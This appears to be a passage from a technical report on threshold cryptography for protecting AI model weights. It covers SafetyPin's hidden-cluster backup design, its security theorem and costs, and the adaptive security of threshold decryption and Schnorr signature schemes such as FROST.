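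The IACR voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It said it would adopt a 2-of-3 threshold and give the trustees a written procedure to follow before and during the election. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

With the 5% figures, changing from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 cuts the chance of a lockout from 14.3% to 0.7%, but raises the chance that enough trustees betray the ballots from 0.01% to 0.7%, a much larger relative change. The exchange is still sensible if the two outcomes are about equally bad, since the combined risk falls from about 14% to about 1.5%. An organisation that considered a breach of ballot secrecy a hundred times worse than a rerun would prefer 3-of-3. It could also avoid the choice by appointing more trustees, since a 3-of-5 committee would have a 0.12% chance of each failure.

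An association can ask its members to vote again, but a developer that lost the data key to its only copy of a model would have to pay for the training again. So it might keep a second encrypted copy, with its own data key under a separate 3-of-5 scheme. If the ten modules fail independently, the chance of losing both copies is about 1 in 750,000. But a thief needs only one copy, so the chance of theft doubles to 0.23%. Compared with this arrangement, a single 6-of-10 scheme using the same ten modules would make theft about 840 times less likely and loss nearly 50 times more likely.

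## How did SafetyPin make the attacker's cost grow with the number of modules?

By 2020, Apple, Google and Signal were using secure hardware to protect backups with a short PIN. As in the Google system described earlier, any one of several modules (typically five) could return a user's backup key, so breaking a single module could expose the backups of millions of users. Adding modules let the provider serve more people but did not make the backups harder to steal.

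*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) describes a backup system in which a thief must either guess the user's PIN or take a fixed fraction of the provider's modules, about 6% in the main configuration. An insider might steal one module and report it as a hardware failure, but would find it much harder to explain the loss of 100.

An ordinary threshold scheme could achieve this by requiring 6% of the fleet for every decryption, but adding modules would not let the system serve more users. In a fleet of 3,100 modules, 194 would have to answer each user. Doubling the fleet would double both the number a thief must take and the number that must answer. At the roughly 1,500 recoveries an hour that the paper estimates for a cheap module, a fleet of either 3,100 or 6,200 could serve about 24,000 users an hour.

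SafetyPin instead gives each user a cluster of 40 modules, however large the fleet is. The same 3,100 modules can then serve about 117,000 users an hour, or a billion a year, and doubling the fleet doubles that capacity. But any 20 modules in the cluster can unlock the user's backup. An attacker who knew which modules were in the cluster would need to compromise fewer than 1% of the fleet, so the design has to keep that information hidden.

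### Hiding the cluster

With N modules in the fleet and n = 40 in each cluster, a phone makes a backup like this:

1. It generates a random data key and encrypts the backup with it.
2. It splits the data key into 40 Shamir shares, any 20 of which recover it.
3. It picks a random public value called a salt and hashes it together with the PIN. The result is a list of 40 module numbers between 1 and N.
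4. It encrypts each share with the public key of the corresponding module on the list.
5. It uploads the salt, the 40 encrypted shares and the encrypted backup to the provider.

No module takes part in these steps. The phone downloads the public keys of the whole fleet, because asking for only the 40 it needs would reveal the cluster.

To recover the backup, the user types the PIN into a new phone, which repeats the hash and contacts the same modules. Each module decrypts its share and returns it, and the phone rebuilds the data key. The phone never sends the PIN to the modules. Contacting the right 40 out of thousands shows that the user knows the PIN.

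Dauterman and colleagues call this *location-hiding encryption*. It works only if an encrypted share doesn't reveal which module can decrypt it. They use a variant of ElGamal that masks the share with a hash of h^r, where h is the module's public key and r is the phone's random number. The accompanying value g^r doesn't depend on the module, and the mask looks random to anyone who cannot compute h^r.

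Hiding matters most against an adaptive attacker, who can study a target's encrypted backup before deciding which modules to take. If the backup named the 40 modules in its cluster, he would need to take only 20 of them. Without the names, he has to choose at random. If he takes a sixteenth of the fleet, the chance that he gets at least 20 of a given user's 40 modules is about 3 in 100 trillion, so even with a billion users, he would probably not unlock a single backup. The chance rises to 0.06% if he takes a quarter of the fleet and 56% if he takes half.

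### Limiting guesses across the fleet

A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so the system must limit the number of guesses. Hiding the cluster makes this limit harder to enforce. In the older systems, each module counts the guesses for its own users, but in SafetyPin each guess leads to a different cluster, and most of the modules that receive the second guess have no record of the first. If each of 3,100 modules allowed ten requests per user, they could answer 31,000 requests about one person, enough for 775 guesses at 40 requests each. Dauterman and colleagues give this as the reason for a shared log in their conference slides.

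Before a recovery, the phone has the provider record the attempt in the log, along with a commitment to the cluster of modules the phone will contact. The log allows one entry per username, though a slight change to the design would allow a small number, such as five. A module releases its share only after receiving proof that the log contains the attempt. Because the commitment fixes the cluster, nobody can reuse the entry to try a second PIN.

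The provider stores the log but may be the attacker, so the modules check its work. Each module keeps a short digest of the log. When the provider adds a batch of entries, it must prove that it has not changed or repeated an old one. If every module checked every entry, the capacity problem would return, so the provider divides the batch into N chunks and each module checks about 128 of them at random. In a fleet of 3,100, that is roughly 4% of the batch. Even if a sixteenth of the modules are corrupt and another sixteenth are slow, the chance that no honest module checks a given chunk is below 2^(−160). A module that finds a false entry refuses to sign the update, which halts the process.

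This calculation assumes that the attacker cannot corrupt modules during the protocol without taking them offline. The log therefore has a weaker guarantee against adaptive corruption than the encryption does.

Users and outside auditors can also read the log if the provider publishes it. Anyone who uses a stolen PIN leaves a record that the victim can find. Under the older systems, the victim might never have known.

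### Revoking access after a recovery

During a recovery, anyone watching the data centre's network can see which cluster of 40 modules the phone contacts. They can later break into 20 of those modules and decrypt a saved copy of the backup. To prevent this, each module alters its private key after returning its share. The altered key no longer decrypts that user's backup but still works for everyone else's. Cryptographers call this *puncturable encryption*.

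Giving every backup its own set of keys would be simpler, but every module in the fleet would have to generate a key pair for every backup. If a phone requested new keys from only the 40 modules in its cluster, the requests would reveal which modules those were.

In the version SafetyPin uses, the private key is an array of numbers, and a module punctures it by deleting the entries that correspond to one user's backup. The array is more than 64 megabytes, but the largest module in the paper's comparison can store only 2 megabytes, and the cheap ones in the prototype have 256 kilobytes.

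The provider's disks therefore hold the array, encrypted under a tree of keys. The module keeps only the root key, which decrypts the keys below it, and so on down to the entries. To delete an entry, the module replaces every key on the path from that entry to the root and erases the old root key. Even if the provider saved all the old encrypted data, it cannot decrypt the deleted entry without that key, so deletion relies on the module erasing it securely. Deleting an entry from the full array takes about 0.65 seconds, compared with 48 minutes to re-encrypt everything.

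Before a phone recovers its backup, an attacker can corrupt up to a sixteenth of the modules without learning anything beyond what he can get by guessing the PIN. After the recovery, he can corrupt every module and still not decrypt that backup. Neither guarantee holds between the phone's first contact with the cluster and the last module's puncture. This window lasts about a second in the prototype, though an attacker who controls the network could presumably lengthen it by delaying messages.

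### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 10 in the paper's full version covers the encryption, separately from the log and the puncturing. It concerns an attack game in which the attacker receives all N public keys and chooses two messages. He then gets the salt and an encryption of one of the messages under a randomly chosen PIN, and must work out which message it is. He may corrupt up to N/16 modules one at a time, and he sees each private key before choosing the next module. With t = n/2, Dauterman and colleagues prove that

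advantage ≤ 2^(−N/4) + N·Q·(Diffie-Hellman advantage) + 3N/(n·|P|) + (encryption advantage)

Here |P| is the number of possible PINs and Q is the number of times the attacker queries the hash function that masks the shares. The proof treats the hash functions as random oracles. The table gives rough sizes for 3,100 modules, clusters of 40 and a million PINs.

| Term | Danger it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
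| 2^(−N/4) | One set of N/16 modules happens to unlock the clusters of unusually many PINs | 2^(−775) |
| N·Q·(Diffie-Hellman advantage) | The attacker reads a share without corrupting its module | About 2^(−64) if Q is 2^60 |
| 3N/(n·\|P\|) | The corrupted modules include half of the hidden cluster | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| Encryption advantage | The attacker breaks the cipher that protects the backup itself | Negligible if the cipher is sound |

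The first term appears as 2^(−N/40) in the last line of the proof. This is probably a misprint, since the theorem and the lemma behind that line both give 2^(−N/4). The difference is unimportant for 3,100 modules because 2^(−77.5) is also negligible, but with 300 modules it would raise the term from 2^(−75) to about 0.6%.

The Diffie-Hellman problem is to compute g^(xr) from g^x and g^r without knowing x or r. The proof's security loss is the factor N·Q, about 2^72 in this example. On the elliptic curve used in the prototype, the standard general-purpose attack with 2^60 steps succeeds with probability about 2^(−136), and multiplying by N·Q raises this to about 2^(−64). A faster attack, such as one using a large quantum computer, would make this term much larger.

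The encryption term depends on the cipher, and the prototype's designers suggest a form of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES with some of its scrambling rounds removed. The attack does not affect systems in use, so it is no reason to enlarge this term for full AES.

The remaining term, the third, is the only one an owner can easily change. It comes from relying on a PIN that somebody might guess.

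### Turning adaptive choice into blind choice

The proof shows that the modules an adaptive attacker has corrupted don't help him choose the next one until he holds enough shares to recover the data key.

The salt is public, so the attacker can compute the cluster for each of the million PINs in advance and look for a set of N/16 modules that would unlock as many PINs as possible. A set unlocks a PIN if it contains at least half of that PIN's cluster. Dauterman and colleagues show that, except with probability 2^(−N/4), no set of that size unlocks more than 3N/n PINs. For the example fleet, this limit is 232.

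The theorem requires the number of PINs, |P|, to be less than 2^(n/2) because of a counting argument in its proof. A fixed set of N/16 modules unlocks a randomly chosen cluster with probability below 2^(−3n/4), which is 2^(−30) for n = 40. The proof multiplies this probability by the number of PINs and the number of sets the attacker could choose. With too many PINs, the result would no longer be small.

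This is why the cluster has 40 modules. For n = 40, the limit is 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is just enough for a million PINs, while for n = 38 it would be 524,288. In the appendix to the conference version, Dauterman and colleagues say they did not measure smaller clusters because the guarantees begin to break down below 40.

To unmask a share whose module he has not corrupted, the attacker would have to query the hash function at h^r, and computing h^r means solving the Diffie-Hellman problem. One could use this attacker to solve a given instance of the problem by guessing which of the N public keys to plant it in and which of his Q queries is the answer. Both guesses would be right once in N·Q tries, which explains the second term.

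The attacker can decrypt the shares of modules he has corrupted, but each share is a random number, and decrypting with the wrong module's key also produces what looks like one. With fewer than 20 genuine shares, he cannot tell whether a corrupted module belonged to the cluster, and Shamir's scheme ensures that he learns nothing about the data key. Choosing modules one at a time therefore gives him no advantage over naming all N/16 at the start. Any set he names unlocks at most 3N/n of the |P| equally likely PINs, so his chance of having the right one is at most 3N/(n·|P|).

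This step depends on the shares containing nothing that identifies the user. In the proof's security game, the phone encrypts only the shares. In the full system, it adds the username to the front of each share before encrypting it, so that the module can check who is asking. An attacker who had corrupted the module that can decrypt a share could then recognise it by the username. Since the PIN determines the whole cluster, that would help the attacker rule out PINs. The theorem does not model this, so its numerical bound does not automatically apply to the full system.

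The theorem also assumes a random PIN. People who choose their own PINs tend to pick some far more often than others, which gives the attacker a better chance than 3N/(n·|P|).

### More modules to take, more PINs to try

The number of modules that the attacker may take without breaking the guarantee grows in proportion to the fleet, but so does the bound on his chance of success. With clusters of 40 and a million PINs, the figures are:

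| Fleet size N | Corrupted modules allowed (N/16) | Bound from PIN guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 1 in 13,300 |
| 3,100 | 194 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 1 in 1,330 |
| 50,000 | 3,125 | 1 in 270 |

The bound rises from row to row because the attacker can corrupt more modules in each. He can guess a PIN, compute its cluster and corrupt enough of those modules to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, he can try another PIN until he reaches his corruption limit, so a higher limit allows more guesses. An attacker who can corrupt only 62 modules gets no more guesses against a fleet of 3,100 than against a fleet of 1,000.

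As the number of modules grows, the attacker must therefore corrupt more of them, but the bound on the attacker's chance of success gets weaker. Dauterman and colleagues show that this weakening is inherent and not a flaw in their proof, because any attacker who can corrupt N/16 modules can test at least N/(16n) PINs. They suggest dividing very large user populations among separate data centres of perhaps 50,000 modules each.

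The 1-in-4,300 figure is an upper bound, and the attacker's true chance may be much lower. With 194 modules, an attacker could corrupt nearly five complete clusters, for a chance of about 5 in a million. The bound is 48 times higher. The best possible attack may lie between the two, since the attacker needs only half of each cluster and can look for PINs whose clusters overlap.

The paper also expresses this bound as security lost compared with one guess at the PIN. The conference version of Dauterman and colleagues' paper gives a loss of 6.81 bits for clusters of 40, which means the attacker's odds are about 112 times better than with a single guess. That figure fits a fleet of 1,500 modules, but the rest of the paper discusses 3,100, for which the theorem gives 7.86 bits, or a factor of 232.

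Lengthening the PIN improves the bound more than changing the fleet does. With a random eight-digit PIN, the theorem would require a cluster of at least 54 modules, and the bound for a fleet of 3,100 modules would fall to 1.7 in a million.

### The prototype and its costs

Dauterman and colleagues built SafetyPin with 100 SoloKeys, $20 USB security keys that they reprogrammed to serve as modules. A Linux computer acted as the provider and an Android phone as the user's device. For comparison, they implemented a system modelled on Apple's and Google's, in which any of five modules could return the key.

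Making a SafetyPin backup took 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for the older design. Recovery from a cluster of 40 took 1.01 seconds, compared with 0.17. Puncturing accounted for about two-thirds of the recovery time. These figures exclude the time to encrypt or decrypt the backup itself and the wait for the log, which the modules might update every ten minutes.

The prototype did not encrypt messages between the phone and the modules. Encryption would have added an estimated 0.3 seconds to a recovery. The researchers generated the large private keys on the Linux computer because each would have taken a SoloKey about 75 hours. A real deployment would have to generate them inside the modules. The researchers extrapolated the figures for the 3,100-module fleet from the 100 devices.

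The experiment tested whether the design was fast enough, and for phone backups it was. It did not test how hard the modules were to break. SoloKeys have no protection against attacks that measure a device's power use or timing, so a provider might prefer fewer, stronger modules. The paper estimates the hardware needed for a billion recoveries a year:

| Module | Fleet size | Corrupted modules tolerated | Hardware cost |
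|---|---|---|---|
| SoloKey | 3,037 | 189 | $60,700 |
| YubiHSM 2 | 1,732 | 108 | $1.1 million |
| SafeNet A700 | 40 | 2 | $738,700 |
| SafeNet A700 | 320 | 10 | $3.0 million |
| SafeNet A700 | 800 | 50 | $14.8 million |

At the listed price of $18,468 per SafeNet module, 320 modules would cost $5.9 million, so the $3.0 million figure appears to be an error. The largest SafeNet fleet would add about 2.5% to the $600 million a year that the paper estimates for storing a billion users' backups.

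Forty SafeNet modules are fast enough to serve all those users, but a cluster of 40 in a fleet of 40 would include every module, so the attacker would know which ones to corrupt. The theorem requires the fleet size N to be more than about 2.7 times the cluster size n, so a cluster of 40 needs a fleet of at least 109 modules. The larger SafeNet fleets include the extra modules for security, and serving users requires little of their added capacity.

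The paper does not measure how hard each device is to break, so it does not show whether 189 SoloKeys are harder to break than 50 SafeNet modules. In their slides, Dauterman and colleagues argue that the cost of physical attacks rises linearly with the number of modules, and that a larger theft is more likely to attract attention. That is plausible for an attacker who removes devices from a rack, but it would not hold for a remote attack on software that all the modules share. The slides suggest using different kinds of module for some protection against such an attack.

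SafetyPin needs 50 to 100 times as many modules as the older backup systems. Each phone must also download about 2 megabytes of new public keys a day, because the modules have to replace their keys after many punctures.

A recovery can also reveal the PIN. An attacker who sees which modules the phone contacts can compute the cluster for every possible PIN until one matches. By then the modules have revoked access to the old backup, but many people keep the same PIN on their new phone. The paper proposes hiding the salt among another set of modules. The researchers had not implemented the check for when a user could safely keep the PIN, and they left a proof of this protection for later work.

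Signal, a messaging service, later chose a much smaller arrangement called SVR3, which divides trust among three types of secure hardware run by three cloud companies. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), who describe SVR3 in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, acknowledge that SafetyPin protects against a more powerful attacker but note that it requires a comparatively large number of modules.

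### Would a company guarding one model meet the conditions?

SafetyPin's guarantee assumes an honest client. For model weights, the client would be the machine that encrypts the data key and, later, any server that recovers it, so malware on either could take the key. Connell and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee for SVR3 users whose devices an attacker has compromised. A developer could meet this condition with a carefully isolated machine used only for recoveries, but would find it harder to meet across many servers running a model for the public.

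The client also needs a secret PIN. A phone user can memorize it, but a company would have to give it to several employees or store it where a server could read it. Either way, a single insider might be able to leak it. The log would still record the insider's recovery attempt, though perhaps too late to stop it.

A company could generate the PIN at random, as the theorem assumes, and make it much longer than six digits. For a random 128-bit secret, the theorem would require a cluster of more than 256 modules. But SafetyPin exists because ordinary users have nowhere safe to keep a secret that long, so a company that can store one safely gains less from the design.

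Each encrypted backup also allows only one recovery, after which the modules can no longer decrypt it. This limit suits a retired or withheld model that the developer may need to restore once. For a model in commercial service, the developer would have to back up the data key again after each recovery, and every recovery would give attackers another opportunity.

The large fleet is the part of SafetyPin that least suits the custody of model weights. A billion phone users can share the cost of 3,100 modules, and each user's cluster is hidden among modules that serve other people. A company with one secret would have to buy and guard hundreds of modules mainly as decoys. The 800 SafeNet modules in the table would cost about a fifth of the $78 million estimated earlier for training GPT-4, so a leading developer could afford them. Spreading them across enough sites might be harder. Dauterman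 and colleagues chose the one-sixteenth limit on compromised modules partly because large companies have more than 16 data centres, so an attacker who seized every module at one site could still be within the limit.

A developer also has little need for SafetyPin's small clusters. The researchers rejected an ordinary threshold scheme because too many modules would have to answer each of a billion users, but a developer that unlocks one model occasionally can wait for 51 modules to respond. An ordinary 51-of-101 scheme would tolerate 50 corrupted modules, as many as SafetyPin's 800-module fleet does, without a PIN or a hidden cluster. But it would need its own proof of security against an attacker who chooses those 50 modules one at a time.

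## What changes when the attacker chooses modules as it goes?

Suppose a developer adopts the 51-of-101 scheme and an attacker takes 50 of the modules one at a time, studying each before he picks the next. If the modules only store Shamir shares, choosing this way doesn't help him. Any 50 or fewer shares are random numbers whatever the secret is, so he can't use the shares he has seen to decide which module to take next.

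Threshold decryption is harder to defend because the attacker can study the public key, a verification key for every module and the responses to past requests before choosing each module to corrupt. Das and colleagues note that many practical schemes have security proofs only against a static attacker.

### The two games

Cryptographers define both kinds of security with a game between the attacker and a referee who runs the modules. The adaptive game in the table is the one Libert and Yung use. The static game differs only in when the attacker chooses modules.

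| Stage | Static game | Adaptive game |
|---|---|---|
| Before the keys exist | The attacker names up to t − 1 modules | Nothing happens |
| Key generation | He receives the public key, all the verification keys and the shares of the modules he named | He receives the public key and all the verification keys |
| First requests | He sends modules ciphertexts of his choice and sees their responses | The same, and at any moment he may pick a module and receive its share |
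| Challenge | He submits two messages and receives an encryption of one of them | The same |
| Further requests | He may send more ciphertexts, but not the challenge | The same, and he may go on taking shares until he has t − 1 |
| End | He guesses which message it was | The same |

An adaptive attacker is free to write a list beforehand and follow it, so a proof for the adaptive game covers static attackers too.

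A protocol that is secure against a static attacker may not be secure against an adaptive one. Brandão and Peralta cite the classic example of a protocol that gives all its powers to a small group of parties and announces the group later. Suppose the group is 10 modules drawn at random from 100. A static attacker, who must choose ten modules in advance, has one chance in 17 trillion of choosing that group, but an adaptive attacker can wait for the announcement and corrupt those ten. SafetyPin's clusters are also small, which is why much of its design is meant to hide them.

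Both games forbid requests about the challenge. This omission matters for custody because an attacker who holds one module of a 3-of-5 scheme might also intercept another module's response while a server is recovering the data key. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025), in *Threshold Public-Key Encryption*, studied games that allow such requests. They found that in these games, a proof of security against an attacker who takes t − 1 modules does not guarantee security against one who takes fewer. An attacker with t − 1 shares needs only one response about the challenge to decrypt it, so the game for that attacker has to forbid such responses. The proof therefore doesn't cover what those responses reveal to an attacker with fewer shares. The known counterexample is artificial, but many published proofs consider only the maximum number of corruptions, so an owner should check which attackers a given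 proof covers.

### Where the proof gets stuck

The security proof for threshold ElGamal assumes that the Decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) problem is hard. The problem is to distinguish g^(αβ) from a random power of g, given g^α and g^β.

The proof uses a simulator, a program that imitates all the modules. It takes g^α as the public key, without having the private key α, and builds the challenge from g^β and a third number, which is either g^(αβ) or random. If the third number is g^(αβ), the challenge is a proper encryption. If it is random, the challenge hides the message completely and no attacker can guess better than chance. The attacker's success rate therefore reveals which case it is, which solves the problem.

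This works only if the attacker cannot tell the simulated modules from real ones, and he can inspect the shares he takes. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the public key is 23 and the simulator does not know the private key, 11. Suppose a static attacker chooses modules 1 and 2. The simulator picks random shares for them, say 2 and 3. For the shares to lie on one curve, module 3's share must be the private key plus 3. The simulator cannot compute that number, but it can compute the matching verification key, 23 · 8³ = 34 modulo 103. The attacker has already made his choice and cannot open module 3, so the simulator never has to produce that share.

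An adaptive attacker can look at the five verification keys and then ask for module 3. The simulator must then produce a number x such that 8^x = 34. With 17 candidates it could try them all, but at realistic sizes it would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem. It can't make up a number either, because the attacker would check it against module 3's verification key, which servers use to catch a corrupt module. Das and colleagues give this as the reason the usual proof for threshold ElGamal fails in the adaptive game.

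### No proof is not an attack

The simulator exists only in the proof. In a real break-in, the attacker gets the one share that the module holds. Nothing in the argument above helps him derive a 51st share from the 50 he has.

In a NIST workshop talk, *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, Crites (2026) cautioned against assuming that a scheme fails against an adaptive attacker just because it lacks a proof of adaptive security. Crites added that a failure, if one existed, could be catastrophic, for instance by letting an attacker empty cryptocurrency wallets.

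For standard threshold ElGamal, Das and colleagues describe a missing proof, not an attack that recovers the private key. TALUS is a threshold signature scheme that its designers proposed to NIST in 2026. According to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), a page on that round of proposals, they had to change their technique because such an attack succeeded against an earlier version.

A scheme can also lose its adaptive security proof but keep a static one. Libert and Yung's design depends on a large number whose three prime factors must stay secret. If the factors leaked, only the static proof would still apply.

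### Guessing the corrupted set

One repair works for almost any scheme that has a static proof. Before the game starts, the simulator guesses which t − 1 modules the attacker will take and prepares shares for those. If he asks for any other module, it gives up. Until then he sees nothing unusual, so his choices cannot depend on the guess, and the guess is right once in C(n, t − 1) tries. That gives

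adaptive advantage ≤ C(n, t − 1) × static advantage

The next table shows the loss for schemes whose static proof gives 128 bits of security, meaning an attack should take about 2^128 steps.

| Scheme | Modules taken | Possible sets | Loss in bits | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 125 |
| 6-of-10 | 5 | 252 | 8 | 120 |
| 20-of-40 | 19 | 131 billion | 37 | 91 |
| 50-of-100 | 49 | 10²⁹ | 96 | 32 |

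For the 51-of-101 scheme, the loss is 97 bits, which leaves a guarantee of about 30 bits. That rules out only attacks that a laptop could finish in seconds. With a majority threshold and more than about 130 modules, no guarantee remains.

The guarantee proved this way shrinks as the owner adds modules, even if no attack exists. If each module has a 5% risk of corruption, moving from 3-of-5 to 20-of-40 cuts the chance of theft from 1 in 860 to about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The same move weakens the proved guarantee by 34 bits, so an owner who relied on the proof alone would conclude that the larger scheme is weaker.

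For a handful of modules, the loss hardly matters. A developer with a 3-of-5 scheme can use ordinary threshold ElGamal and accept a guarantee ten times weaker than the static one. With a hundred modules, the developer could make up for the lost bits by using larger numbers. A 521-bit elliptic curve starts with roughly 256 bits of security, so about 160 would remain after a loss of 97. Every operation would be slower, but that is tolerable for a key that servers seldom need.

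The loss also depends on how the modules' keys are related. SafetyPin's proof loses only a factor of N·Q because the modules have unrelated keys, so the simulator has to guess only one module rather than a whole set.

### Helping the simulator

An attacker who corrupts a module gets everything in its memory, including old random numbers and half-finished calculations. The simulator therefore has to produce a history that fits every message the module has sent. Libert and Yung recount that in 1999 Canetti and colleagues made this easier by having modules erase local data as soon as they no longer need it, so the simulator doesn't have to account for the erased data.

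For RSA signatures, the method required all the modules to refresh their shares together after every signature. This in effect turned a t-of-n scheme into n-of-n, so one failed module could stop the system. Later designs dropped this requirement but still relied on erasure. Jarecki and Lysyanskaya then removed the need for erasure from a threshold decryption scheme, but each decryption required a great deal of communication between modules.

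An owner who uses a security proof that assumes erasure is relying on the hardware to erase data, and a forgotten backup of a module's memory would make that assumption false without anyone noticing.

Non-committing encryption is used for the messages that modules send each other, such as the pieces of shares they exchange during key generation. The attacker can record the ciphertexts and later corrupt the recipient to get the decryption key. With ordinary encryption, the ciphertext and key fit only one message, so if a simulator had to send a ciphertext before it could work out the right message, the attacker can tell the simulation from a real run. Non-committing encryption lets the simulator send a ciphertext first and later find a key that decrypts it to the right message.

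The simplest example of non-committing encryption is a one-time pad, in which the sender adds a secret random number to the message. Modulo 17, the ciphertext 5 decrypts to 14 if the key is 8 and to 1 if the key is 4. The pad must be as long as everything it encrypts, which is practical for 32-byte shares. Brandão and Peralta suggest that non-committing encryption could be excessive where it serves only to complete a proof and has no practical benefit.

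Cryptographers can also make a stronger assumption, called the one-more discrete logarithm assumption. The simulator receives t powers of g with unknown exponents, and an imaginary helper that will solve t − 1 discrete logarithms. Under this assumption, nobody can efficiently find all t exponents. Each time the adaptive attacker takes a module, the simulator uses the helper once to get the share. After t − 1 corruptions, a successful attack would give the simulator the last exponent, contradicting the assumption. Bacho and Loss used this assumption in 2022 to prove adaptive security for threshold BLS, a widely used signature scheme. They also needed the algebraic group model, which assumes that an attacker makes new powers of g only by combining the ones it has received, in a way the simulator can see. Both are plausible, but cryptographers have less experience with them than with the plain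 discrete logarithm problem.

### Decryption schemes built for an adaptive attacker

Libert and Yung were the first to combine adaptive security, resistance to chosen ciphertexts and short shares in a threshold decryption scheme whose modules work without communicating with each other. At each step of their proof, the simulator has either the true shares or versions disguised by an extra random factor, so it can always answer a corruption request. Their scheme avoids random oracles but needs a group whose size is the product of three secret primes. That product must be infeasible to factor, so it is thousands of bits long, compared with about 256 for an ordinary elliptic curve.

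Das and colleagues keep the ordinary curve and change what the modules hold. In their version of threshold ElGamal:

1. Module i holds xᵢ, its share of the private key, and also yᵢ, a share of zero.
2. To decrypt, it returns u^(xᵢ) · H^(yᵢ), where H is a hash of the ciphertext.
3. The server combines the responses with the usual Lagrange weights. The weighted shares of zero add up to zero, so H drops out and the result is u^x as before.

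In the 3-of-5 example, the polynomial 4x + 6x² gives modules 1, 2 and 3 shares of zero equal to 10, 15 and 15. With the weights 3, −3 and 1, these shares sum to 30 − 45 + 15 = 0.

The second share is useful only in the security proof, where it gives the simulator more freedom. Module i's verification key becomes g^(xᵢ) · h^(yᵢ), where h is another fixed number. Many different pairs of shares fit the same key. The simulator puts the unsolved problem in h instead of the private key. It generates every share itself, using a second secret that isn't zero, so it can reveal a convincing pair for whichever module the attacker takes. The random oracle model then allows it to choose the hash values so that decryptions still come out right.

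A stronger version adds another share of zero to each module and also resists chosen ciphertexts. For this version Das and colleagues prove that

advantage ≤ 2 · (DDH advantage) + (terms divided by p or p²)

where p is the size of the group, about 2^256 on the curve they tested. The number of modules n appears only in a term divided by p². With 101 modules, that term stays below 2^(−380) even if the attacker makes 2^60 requests of each relevant kind. The loss is therefore about one bit for five modules and one bit for 101, where guessing the set would cost 97.

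The extra computation is modest. In a test on a laptop-class chip with t = 64, a module took 3.9 milliseconds to respond in the stronger version and 1.9 in the static scheme it builds on. Combining the responses took 182 milliseconds instead of 107. An HSM would probably be slower, but either delay would be negligible compared with the time a server needs to load terabytes of weights.

Shoup (2025), in *Back to the future*, reached a similar result with a minor change to a threshold decryption scheme that he and Gennaro published in 1998. One variant can replace the old scheme in a running system without changing the public key. This would suit an owner whose data keys are already encrypted under the old scheme, because the new modules could still decrypt them.

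These curve-based schemes all depend on DDH, which a large quantum computer would break. Lattice problems are the main alternative. *Adaptively CCA-Secure Threshold Decryption from Lattices with Polynomial Modulus* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two adaptively secure schemes that avoid the very large numbers earlier lattice designs seemed to need. Each decryption leaks a little about the shares, so the proofs hold only for a limited number of decryptions. That limit would be a serious restriction for a public service, but it could be acceptable for a retired model that the developer unlocks twice a year, provided the modules enforce the limit on attackers as well.

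### Approving a release with signatures

Modules can sign as well as decrypt. For example, t modules might jointly sign a statement that a particular server may load the weights. Cryptographers' recent arguments about adaptive attackers have centred on signatures, largely because of standardisation. Much of the debate concerns FROST, a two-round threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures that is already in use.

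A Schnorr signature contains the number z = r + c·x, where x is the private key, r is a one-time random number and c is a hash that depends on g^r and the message. The usual proof runs the attacker until it forges a signature, rewinds it to the moment it received c, and gives it a different value c′. The values z and z′ from the two forgeries reveal the private key, since x = (z − z′)/(c − c′).

*Adaptively Secure 5 Round Threshold Signatures from MLWE/MSIS and DL with Rewinding* explains why adaptive corruption breaks this argument. After the rewind, the attacker may take different modules. In a 3-of-5 scheme, he might take modules 1 and 2 in the first run and 3 and 4 in the second, so the simulator needs four genuine shares. Three are enough to compute the private key, so a simulator with four would have had the answer from the start, and the proof would establish nothing. If he takes only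 one module in each run, the simulator needs only two shares and the argument still holds.

This explains why the limit is often half the usual number of corruptions. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves FROST adaptively secure up to that limit, on the same assumptions as its static proof. In a 51-of-101 scheme, the proof covers an attacker who takes 25 modules but not one who takes 50.

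In *On the Adaptive Security of Key-Unique Threshold Signatures*, Ciampi, Crites and colleagues (2025) gave a precise reason why going further is hard. They call a scheme key-unique if each public key has only one matching private key, as in standard threshold ElGamal. For key-unique threshold signatures, they showed that broad classes of proof cannot establish security against the full number of corruptions from any non-interactive assumption, including DDH. For Schnorr signatures above the halfway limit, a natural class of rewinding proofs fails even with one-more assumptions.

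These results concern methods of proof, but Crites and Stewart (2025) came closer to an attack in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*. They defined a search problem about sets of numbers and showed that an adaptive attacker who could solve it quickly could work out which modules to corrupt to forge a signature with fewer than t shares. Solving it would not help a static attacker in this way. The result applies to many Schnorr schemes, including FROST, and means that nobody can prove these schemes fully adaptively secure without modifying them or assuming that the search problem is hard.

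It is not known whether this problem is hard. In January 2026 Crites said that there was no known easy solution and that the problem is equivalent to one in coding theory. Researchers have proved many versions of the coding problem NP-hard, though not quite for the sizes that Schnorr signatures use. If the problem turned out to be easy, these would be the first natural protocols known to be secure against static attackers but insecure against adaptive ones.

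The subject is still unsettled. *Fully Adaptive Schnorr Threshold Signatures* (Maller, Crites and Komlo, 2023) proved several levels of adaptive security for a three-round scheme called Sparkle+. Two years later, Crites and Stewart included Sparkle among the schemes that need a modification or a new assumption to reach full adaptive security.

Crites and colleagues reduced the full adaptive security of FROST itself to a new problem, low-dimensional vector representation (LDVR), which is closely related to the search problem. For some combinations of threshold and fleet size, including some above the halfway limit, they proved that LDVR is hard even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. At the full t − 1 corruptions, the hardness of LDVR has to be assumed.

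Other cryptographers changed the scheme instead. The table lists the main fully adaptive schemes. In it, AOMDL stands for a variant of the one-more discrete logarithm assumption.

| Scheme | Rounds | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| FROST, unmodified | 2 | AOMDL and LDVR |
| ms-FROST | 2 | AOMDL |
| FaFROST+ | 2 | AOMDL |
| Three-round Schnorr scheme of 2026 | 3 | Discrete logarithm |

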